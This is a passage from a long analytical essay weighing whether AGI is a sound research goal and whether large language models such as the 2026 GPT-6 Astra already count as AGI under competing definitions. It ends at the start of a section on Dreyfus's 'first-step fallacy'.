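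AGI advocates can borrow this argument, but Newell did not apply it to AI. He thought that AI had "the ingredients of accumulation", because new programs kept doing everything that earlier ones did and more. Later specialised systems often did not meet that standard. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) discusses IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to reprogram Watson significantly to use its technology in insurance or call centres, which the paper compares to a person needing brain surgery before each new kind of task.

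By 2005, senior figures in mainstream AI were also worried. Ronald Brachman gave a presidential address to the field's main scientific society, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), published as Brachman (2006), *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*. He described the view that AI had broken up into specialities with little interest in one another. He argued that this could defeat the field's purpose, because intelligent behaviour comes from many components working together, none of them intelligent in isolation, and a divided field has no place for studying how they interact. Bobrow (2005), *AAAI: It's Time for Large-Scale Systems*, likewise said that the most important challenge facing AI was getting components to interact in larger systems.

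Brachman and Bobrow wanted somebody to connect the parts, but Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, thinks researchers are building the wrong ones. He argues that engineers can easily pass data between separately built modules, but that the modules won't work together consistently because they rest on different assumptions. He suspects that reasoning, learning and planning are aspects of one mechanism, in which case it might be simpler to reproduce all of them together than any one alone. He compares this to a tree, which we can grow even though we can't make a leaf by itself.

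Wang also compares general intelligence to a pair of hands. For any job, someone can design a tool that does it better than bare hands, but a bundle of tools does not replace the hands. He therefore wants a general core that chooses a specialised tool based on what each one is for, checks the result, and works on the problem itself when no tool fits.

In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson trace the trouble to how mainstream researchers set up a problem. These researchers specify the correct output for each input, find an algorithm that produces it, and run that algorithm on a computer. A person may handle the same problem differently next week, after learning something in between. Wang and colleagues think a method designed to be exactly repeatable leaves out this kind of change.

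These analogies and suspicions don't prove that assembly must fail. Intelligence might be more like an aircraft than a tree. But they reveal a gap in the containment claim, because solved parts yield a whole only if somebody also works out how they fit together. Brachman, who had good reason to defend mainstream AI, thought too few people were working on that.

### Deutsch's charge and the early projects

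In an essay abridged on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), the physicist David Deutsch wrote that the AGI field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. He nevertheless thinks AGI must be possible, because of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

He blames bad philosophy for the failure. In his view, people create knowledge as Karl Popper described, by guessing at explanations and then criticising them. He writes that researchers who imagine an AGI as a machine for turning experiences and rewards into ideas are like doctors who treat infections by balancing the bodily humours. Nobody will build an AGI, he argues, until someone understands how a program could create new explanations.

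This account makes the charge hard to refute, because partial successes such as a better chatbot or game player count as progress in a different field. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a later talk in which Deutsch put it as "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI".

It also weakens the charge as evidence that AGI is far away. Deutsch finds it plausible that a single idea is missing, since the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees are small and must contain whatever makes us general. (Those differences act on an ape brain that evolution had already built, and engineers have no such brain to start from.) If only one idea is missing, we should expect no visible progress until somebody has it, whether that takes a year or a century.

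Deutsch has since accepted a test for AGI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a September 2025 conversation in which Altman suggested that a language model might solve quantum gravity. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that he would be convinced if a future GPT-8 solved it and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer.

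Goertzel answered the 2012 essay in the same month, in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that AGI is possible and that it differs from narrow AI, but he didn't think the field needed a philosophical breakthrough. He blamed the lack of AGI on weak hardware, scarce funding, and the difficulty of integrating complex components when the behaviour of the whole depends on each one. His approach relies on what he calls "cognitive synergy", which Wang and Goertzel explain as several processes helping one another to solve problems.

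The projects themselves had modest results. Cyc ended up as a useful database and a specialised inference engine. Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts that Newell pursued his idea of one program for many tasks in Soar, a general problem-solving architecture that he presented as a unified theory of cognition and worked on until his death in 1992. Other researchers continued the work, and in 1997 Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in a large US military exercise. This was an achievement, but the programs depended on thousands of rules that people had written for that purpose.

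NARS, Wang's reasoning system, comes closer to a general learner. Wang builds in only a language for representing knowledge, rules of inference and a control mechanism, and the system has to learn everything else from experience. He reports that reasoning, learning, planning and categorising all emerge from this single mechanism. But most of the evidence comes from his own publications, and NARS handles a much narrower range of tasks than a modern chatbot. Goertzel and his collaborators launched OpenCog in 2008 to combine several methods around a shared store of knowledge. They used it to control virtual animals and robots, and later began rebuilding it as Hyperon.

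In *Architectures for Intelligent Systems*, the computer scientist John Sowa observed that special-purpose programs succeeded commercially, while general ones had not got beyond "clever demos". He listed several possible explanations, including that computers can't simulate human intelligence and that nobody had yet found the right architecture. We can't tell from the failures alone which explanation is correct.

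AGI researchers also found it hard to build on one another's work. Adams and colleagues met in 2009 to draw up a roadmap and discovered that they had no defined starting point or agreed destination. They remark that there are nearly as many AGI architectures as researchers. Newell had complained that psychologists' results did not accumulate, and by Adams and colleagues' account, neither did those of AGI researchers. Deutsch's "no progress whatever" is too strong, but what these projects' systems could do in 2012 offered little evidence against it.

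### What the rise of large language models shows

Most of the ingredients of today's LLMs came from research on specialised problems. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all LLMs. Its inventors, most of them at Google, built it for machine translation and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Engineers had long used next-word prediction in speech recognition and translation. The network that convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning in 2012 classified photographs. None of this work required a belief in AGI, and the AGI projects NARS and OpenCog did not contribute a major component. Critics can fairly say that the breakthrough came from outside the separate AGI programme.

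The advocates can point out that people trying to build AGI paid to make these models large. Legg, who proposed the name AGI, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with the aim of building it, and OpenAI's founders announced the same aim in 2015. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018. GPT-3 followed two years later with about 1,500 times as many parameters, and it could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. A company that only wanted better translation software would have had little reason to spend so much on a model with no definite use. Still, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were also training larger and larger language models by 2020, so the scaling might well have happened without OpenAI, though perhaps later.

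Each side also made a prediction that failed. Developers made LLMs by training one network on one task, not by joining a finished translator, parser and question-answering program. The network turned out to do all of these jobs, often better than specialists' programs. This counts against the original containment claim, that solving the parts yields the whole. It also looks rather like Wang's tree, since the functions appeared together.

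Wang argued that nobody could derive a general method from problem-specific solutions, because their designers mix general principles with tricks that work only in one domain. The transformer is a counterexample. Its designers built it for translation, but so little of the design was specific to that task that other researchers soon used it for images and proteins. LLMs still fall short of Wang's own standard, because their parameters normally don't change after release.

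Goertzel was right that faster hardware and more money would bring much more general systems, but the money went to a method he had not chosen. The charge that AGI research has been fruitless is therefore fairly accurate for the AGI community that began meeting in 2006. It is much less accurate for AGI as a goal, which motivated people to found and finance two of the laboratories that developed LLMs into what they are today.

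### Whether AGI should be the field's north star

A goal can attract money and still be a bad one. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six obstacles to choosing good research goals, which they call "traps", and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a trap they call the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing. They don't object to disputed concepts as such, and they mention that some scholars of privacy think disagreement over its meaning is useful. An advocate of AGI research can avoid the trap by stating a definition and a threshold, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that Morris and colleagues did much of this.

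Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think AGI is "supercharging bad science", because a vague goal invites claims that nobody can refute. In one of their examples, researchers described a model as showing "imagination" because it could link objects with their wider visual context, without asking whether this resembled the human ability. Researchers also present open-ended exploration as if they had set out to test a definite hypothesis. These are real faults, but they are common throughout machine learning, including in work unrelated to AGI. To show that AGI makes them worse, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would need to compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't, and they don't.

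Another trap is to treat a goal as purely technical when it involves social and ethical choices. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence as an example. That formula counts success at any goal, so it does not favour the abilities that one culture admires. But it doesn't give a reason for society to want machines that score highly on it, and people who treat the definition as a reason to build them are making this mistake.

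Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call it a "goal lottery" when luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that lacks merit. Researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring money and prestige, even when they are poor predictors of performance in real use. Chance also affects which methods a field adopts. The field neglected deep learning for decades, for reasons that turned out to be poor, and revived it in the 2010s partly because it suited the available hardware. This example helps the AGI advocates' case too. They were an unfashionable minority in 2006, and they would have had more support if the field had spread its resources over many approaches.

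The argument about "generality debt" is harder to answer. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the later work that a shortcut creates. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that developers create a similar debt when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system meant for every purpose has none. A hospital can still test a general model on the particular work it will do there, but the debt is that somebody has to run such tests for every use.

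The last trap is exclusion, because AGI's promoters expect it to affect everyone, yet few people have a say in what gets built. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports of an agreement under which OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. They also complain that AGI researchers claim to be recreating human intelligence while ignoring what psychologists know about it, and that universities can't afford the computing power that the leading companies use. The cost of computing is a weaker objection to AGI in particular, since large-scale training would favour rich companies whatever they called their goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such disparities exist in all AI research.

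They recommend that researchers set much more specific goals, pursue many different ones, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. They admit they can't rule out that better definitions could rescue AGI as the field's main goal, but they answer that people usually want such a goal because it unifies a field, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the words "intelligence" and "general" promise so much that careful definitions won't stop the exaggeration.

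If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it at least as much, so it conflicts with their demand for specificity. Their argument for pluralism is better, but it is an argument only against putting most of the field's resources into AGI, so some laboratories could still pursue AGI alongside everything else.

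### When a special-purpose system is better

Hurricane forecasting shows what specialisation can still achieve. Google DeepMind developed a model specifically for tropical storms, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began to use it in 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, it predicted storms' paths more accurately than the Global Forecast System, the US government's main conventional weather model. DeepMind was founded to build AGI, so one company can do both general and specialised research.

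In competitive programming, by contrast, a general-purpose model outperformed a specialised system. OpenAI entered the specialised system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. For each problem, o1-ioi generated many candidate programs, and a procedure that OpenAI's engineers had designed by hand selected which ones to submit. It finished in the 49th percentile. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reported that its later general-purpose model, o3, reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems without that procedure. In training, o3 had learned to write simple, slow programs to check its faster ones. The comparison was uneven because o3 was a newer and stronger model, but it shows that months of specialised engineering can lose their value when the next general model comes out.

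The difference probably lies in the data and the kind of task. Programming problems and their solutions are text, which general models already learn from in great quantities, and a computer can check answers automatically during training. Storm forecasting depends on large sets of physical measurements, and the task changes little from season to season, so a dedicated model is worth building. Few tasks are as valuable and stable as that. An office may have a thousand small jobs that each come up twice a year, and nobody will build a separate system for each. A general model can attempt them all, and it can also run a specialised program when one exists, much as a hand uses a tool in Wang's analogy.

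## Whether today's models already are AGI

A general model that can attempt all thousand of an office's small jobs looks a lot like AGI, and some researchers say that it is. This is the newer form of the containment claim. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence is broad competence at about the level of a human being.
2. Current models have broad competence at about that level.
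3. Therefore current models have general intelligence, and AGI exists.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Some critics reject the first premise, that competence is enough. They say it also matters how a system produces its answers, whether it keeps learning, or whether it has a body. Others accept it but think the models are less competent than their test scores suggest.

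### The argument in 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the chatbots of the day had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. The models could discuss any topic that people write about online, perform many kinds of task, work in dozens of languages, and handle images as well as text. The two writers thought it especially important that users could also teach the models a new task in the prompt. The engineers of a narrow system decide what it will do and collect data for that purpose, but a chatbot's user can ask for something no engineer planned for. For example, a user can explain that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some, and "give" and "take" would be a correct answer.

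In the 2023 essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here," Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared the leading language models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was already general. They argued that a model can likewise be general even if it invents court cases and makes arithmetic mistakes.

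The comparison works for generality but not for competence. A slow computer will eventually solve any problem that its program and memory allow, whereas a weak language model may still be wrong however long it runs. Their claim is also narrower than their title, because it covers only information tasks that people can pose and answer in words and that have a measurable result. This leaves out cooking a meal and perhaps running a school.

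Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave four reasons why people were reluctant to agree: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, replied that only the doubts about the tests were a good objection and that the others were straw men. This is a little harsh, because some supporters of rival theories argue that a system needs explicit symbols and rules to reason.

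Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish two versions of that criticism. The first is that a network without built-in symbols will never perform well, which a good enough performance would refute. The second is that such a network would not count as intelligent however well it performed. They reply that passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, we should fix the test.

### The argument in *Nature*

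By early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, had gone further, arguing in a *Nature* commentary that current LLMs are AGI by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they require breadth, or ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within each domain. They do not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these.

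They sort the evidence into three tiers rather than relying on one decisive test. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any humans achieve. They judge that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than we require of other people before we call them intelligent.

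They also answered a series of objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes and philosophers then debated in the comments:

- **Models make things up.** Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. One commenter answered that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which subjects she is weak on, while a model's errors are hard to predict.
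- **Models only recombine their training data.** If so, they should fail on problems that are really new. This objection has aged badly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open mathematical problems, one of which dated from 1999, and published proofs that a computer can check, as Huxiu reports.
- **Models have no goals of their own.** Chen and colleagues compare them with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked. The commenter Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and that the comparison simply assumes it doesn't.
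- **Models need far more data than children do.** The reply is that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess skill, but for Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, the difference in learning speed is exactly what matters.

Chen and colleagues rely heavily on fairness. They argue that we never look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we shouldn't demand this of machines. But treating people and machines equally does not mean drawing the same conclusion when they pass the same exam. As Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already explained, when a person passes a law exam, we assume that she can also do many related things, because in people those abilities go together. Developers can tune a model to the kind of questions on the exam, so we can infer less about its other abilities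 from a pass. We can credit a person with general intelligence on weak evidence because we already know a great deal about people. We need more evidence to do the same for a model, and much more was available by 2026.

### Redefinition, novelty and different routes to the same answer

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the 2023 essay. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus then replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that the claim succeeds only by changing what AGI means. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable until people began to equate AGI with high benchmark scores or economically useful work.

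The term's original meaning was less settled than that. Legg has said that when he proposed the name, nobody thought it needed a detailed definition, and Gubrud's 1997 definition already mentioned industrial and military uses. Still, adaptability was central to what Goertzel, Wang and Legg wanted, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that a high score on a familiar test does not establish adaptability.

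Quattrociocchi and colleagues' point about novelty is therefore more important. Developers often train models on the benchmarks or on artificial data that closely resemble them, and the models may then do badly when conditions change slightly. They cite medical research in which models kept answering correctly even when key information was missing, which suggests that the models were not using it. The models also became unstable after minor changes to the questions.

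They also point to modest economic effects, such as a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker evidence, because it is a forecast and because firms may be slow to adopt a capable system for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

Finally, they argue that different processes can produce the same output. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that showed people from those that didn't. The pigeons could then sort new pictures, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people. In a more recent study, language models and human raters often agreed on which news sources were reliable but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

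Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show that behaviour is a poor guide to intelligence. But withholding judgement is also behaviour, and the researchers found the difference by looking at more of what the raters did, not by looking inside the models. Likewise, we could show a pigeon's limits by giving it a task that requires knowing what a person is. Both examples are good reasons to test more widely, but they don't show that a system could pass every test we might reasonably set and still lack intelligence.

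Some of the paper's factual claims soon became outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down the models' mathematical results as recombinations of existing techniques, applied to problems that were sometimes merely obscure. Within months, OpenAI had published its computer-checked proofs for ten open problems. By September it had also disclosed that an internal model had generated a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The paper's complaint that models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set their tasks has held up better.

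### What Brockman and Huang said in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

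Brockman was vaguer still in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch. He said the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next. Headlines such as Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* left out these qualifications.

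On September 6, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." The post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*, also congratulated OpenAI. Nvidia had made the chips that trained Astra and had invested in OpenAI.

Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a test for AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang gave no definition and that Brockman was using one of OpenAI's descriptions of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if Brockman meant that phrase, it doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or how much smarter.

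Brockman's colleagues also disagreed with him. Huxiu reports that about a week earlier Altman had said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, though he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. At about the same time Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that the company was 80% of the way there.

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus was kinder about the model itself. In remarks quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, on a physics forum, he called it "pretty impressive" and felt vindicated that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, as he had long said AI systems should.

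Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Many such failures would count against Astra, but a few would not settle whether it is AGI. Some adults can't recognise faces, which most eight-year-olds do easily, and nobody doubts that those adults have general intelligence. Matching all human cognitive abilities is also a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI set.

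Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a more basic objection in the same article. She did not accept that Astra was AGI, because there is no stable definition or measure to judge it by. This is a good reason not to declare confidently either that Astra is AGI or that it falls short.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, whose website links to the field's annual conference and journal, responded on September 10 with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. It starts from the premise that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

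Two of the oldest proposals concern conversation and creativity. The first is Turing's Imitation Game, the original Turing Test. The second, the Lovelace Test, requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. For both, the Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. The evidence on conversation is strong. In a 2025 UC San Diego study, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

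Other proposals would assess machines in the ways we assess people. One is to use psychometric tests, as Hendrycks and colleagues later did. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university and graduate, and the Nilsson Employment Test requires it to do the jobs that people do for pay. Astra's benchmark scores bear on parts of these proposals, though they don't show that it could hold a job for a year. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. The model scored lower on two tests closer to office work, with 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

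Several tests for AGI require a body. In the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains. The Society also lists benchmarks for robots and driverless cars. A model's scores in mathematics and software are little evidence of how it would do on any of these.

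Other tests measure adaptation. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test would place a system in a series of automatically generated environments and adjust to its speed and ability. The closest test that anyone has given Astra is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. These scores are some evidence of the competence under novelty that Quattrociocchi and colleagues had asked for, though only within small games that follow fixed rules.

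The Society judges that Astra's results are evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody has directly evaluated the model on others. It also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems when judging whether one of them is AGI. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it afterwards. The proof is still subject to independent scrutiny.

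### Who has moved the bar

Advocates usually respond to this scepticism by arguing that critics raise the standard each time a machine meets it, a pattern called the AI effect. The Turing Test seems a clear case. For decades it was the best-known standard for machine intelligence, but once models began to pass it, critics said it measured the judges' gullibility.

However, many critics had said so long before. The philosopher Ned Block published a famous objection to the test in 1981, and Hayes and Ford attacked it in 1995, when no program was near passing it. These critics did not move the goalposts, because they rejected the test before a machine passed it.

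The phrase "stochastic parrot", a label for models that supposedly repeat patterns without understanding, is a better example of a shifting standard. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that it covers several different claims. One is that a model only tracks which words tend to follow which, with no meaningful internal representation. This fairly described the simple language models of 2010. A critic who loses the argument over that claim can switch to another without admitting it.

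Forrester, a research firm, accuses Marcus of moving the bar towards superintelligence. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on ten tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. The list works well as a sufficient test of general intelligence and is unfair only if critics treat passing it as necessary, because nearly everyone alive would fail.

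ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how to avoid the charge. When the foundation launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, it said a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was consistent in declining to call Astra AGI. It also admitted that it had wrongly expected machines to need more moves than people even in games they solved. Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now plans harder tests but is keeping its definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Changing a test is legitimate when the old one can no longer show whether a system meets the definition.

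Advocates have also changed their definitions of AGI, usually to make them easier to meet. In 2023 Huang defined AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, according to the blog Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026). In March 2026 he accepted a podcaster's definition, an AI that could start and run a company worth more than a billion dollars, and said this was possible now. TechSpot (2026) adds that he did not think AI could run Nvidia, and that on a later earnings call he described the milestone as senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. But people normally call an AI that is good at certain tasks *narrow*.

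OpenAI's standard has softened as well. Its charter measures AGI by performance at paid work, but in September its president, Greg Brockman, described AGI as a feeling and a spiritual concept. He told Stratechery that the company had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that this hadn't happened. Information Age reports that Altman has since called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

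Even Chen and colleagues seem to change their standard partway through. They begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noted that they had themselves started from human abilities, and that controlling movement might be one of those. They could answer that motor control isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to say what counts as cognitive.

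### A machine that looks everything up

The first premise equates intelligence with competence, and Block's 1981 thought experiment is the classic objection. In it, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time a judge types a message, a machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing Test, but it only searches a list, and any intelligence belongs to the people who wrote that list.

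Nobody could build this machine. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so there are about 2^1,000, or 10^301, plausible conversations of a thousand letters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who used the example against Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous, says the size doesn't matter, because if an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behaviour, then intelligence can't consist of behaviour.

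He is right about the definition, so Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can't say that passing a test is enough whatever the mechanism. But behaviour can still be excellent evidence of intelligence, and a system's size affects how strong that evidence is. An LLM fits in a data centre and can't hold a list of all possible conversations, so it has to work out its answers to a new one in some other way. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can be small, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

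His advice about evidence is more useful. We infer intelligence from behaviour because intelligence best explains the behaviour, and we should use everything we know when we choose an explanation. Developers train models on a large share of what people have written, so memory is a serious rival explanation when a model answers a familiar question, but a poor one when the model learns a new game or proves an open conjecture.

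### A person who cannot form new memories

Many critics think a system must keep learning after release to count as AGI. Henry Molaison's case is one reason to doubt this. After a surgeon removed parts of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, Molaison could hardly form new memories of facts or events for the rest of his life, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on an intelligence test. On Daily Nous, David Duffy compared LLMs to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and added that such people don't lack general intelligence.

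If Molaison had general intelligence, lasting learning of facts can't be necessary for it. But he is only a partial match for a model with frozen parameters. He could still acquire some physical skills through practice, and before the operation he had learned as people ordinarily do, from far less text than a model needs. He also could not have held most jobs without constant help. His case therefore supports Chen and colleagues on what intelligence requires, but it doesn't help show that today's models meet OpenAI's work-based definition of AGI.

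People with amnesia often rely on notebooks, and models can do the same. Brockman told Stratechery that he did not care whether a model's memory sits in its parameters or in notes it writes for itself, as long as the model can learn from its user and adapt. He said that notes had worked surprisingly well. His view is sensible if notes are enough for that kind of learning. They can hold a client's address, but reading about how to negotiate is a poor substitute for having learned to do it.

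### A person who cannot move

Chen and colleagues use the example of Stephen Hawking to argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body. He communicated for years almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. He would have failed the coffee test, so passing it can't be a requirement for general intelligence.

Conner objected that Hawking was still an embodied person with aims of his own, and that people who insist on a body mostly care about feedback from an environment. Hawking had also grown up with a working body and was not diagnosed until he was 21. His case shows that a mind can keep its general intelligence after losing movement, but not that it could develop general intelligence without ever having moved.

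LLMs are the best evidence on whether intelligence requires a body, since they acquired a wide range of abilities without learning by handling physical objects. A computer can also provide feedback. Astra, for example, can click a button, see what happens and try something else. The remaining objection is that a system that has mainly read about the physical world might understand it poorly. Tests of physical reasoning can settle that, even if people still disagree about whether intelligence requires a body.

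### One model under several definitions

Whether Astra was AGI in September 2026 depends on which of the main definitions you use. ARC Prize gave its own verdict, and the other entries are inferences from the published evidence.

| Definition | What it requires | Does GPT-6 Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competence at nearly any information task that people can put into words | Yes, as the chatbots of 2023 already did |
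| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's, without a body or independent goals | Yes, as earlier models already did |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 1 | Results equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's on most cognitive tasks | Yes, as the chatbots of 2023 already did |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 2 | At least the median skilled adult's performance on most cognitive tasks | Unclear, because the published tests cover too few of the tasks |
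| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Not shown; scores on office-type tests are middling |
| ARC Prize | Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Not claimed, despite better-than-human efficiency in its games |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's level in all ten groups of mental abilities | Probably not, if it still cannot store lasting memories as a person does |
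| Wang | Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Partly, since it adapts during a task and through notes |

Earlier models had already met the definitions of AGI that Astra clearly meets. Under most of the other definitions, Astra still either doesn't qualify or its status is undecided. Level 2 is the threshold that Astra is most likely to have been the first to cross, if it was the first to cross any, but nobody has run enough of the tests to know. So people can reasonably say that AGI arrived in 2023 or that it hasn't arrived yet, but there is little basis for dating it to September 2026.

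## Whether it is too early to build AGI

Most critics who deny that AGI has arrived don't think it is impossible. They think that nobody yet knows how to build it, and some conclude that people should leave the project alone for now. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI depends on essential ideas that nobody has had yet.
2. Present methods won't supply those ideas, however much developers improve them.
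3. Therefore people who work directly on AGI now are wasting their effort or aiming it at the wrong thing.

The conclusion that it is too early to build AGI also depends on the missing ideas coming sooner from other work. Other work does sometimes supply what a field lacks. Neural networks for recognising photographs needed fast graphics chips, which engineers developed for video games, so a researcher in 1990 could reasonably have waited for them. But no other industry is likely to produce a theory of general learning as a by-product, so somebody has to look for it.

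### Dreyfus, Lighthill and Mitchell

In the 1960s AI researchers presented each new program as tangible progress towards human-level intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that, by this standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards reaching the moon. The climber does get higher with every branch, but no tree is tall enough to reach the moon. Dreyfus later called the mistake the "first-step fallacy" and credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

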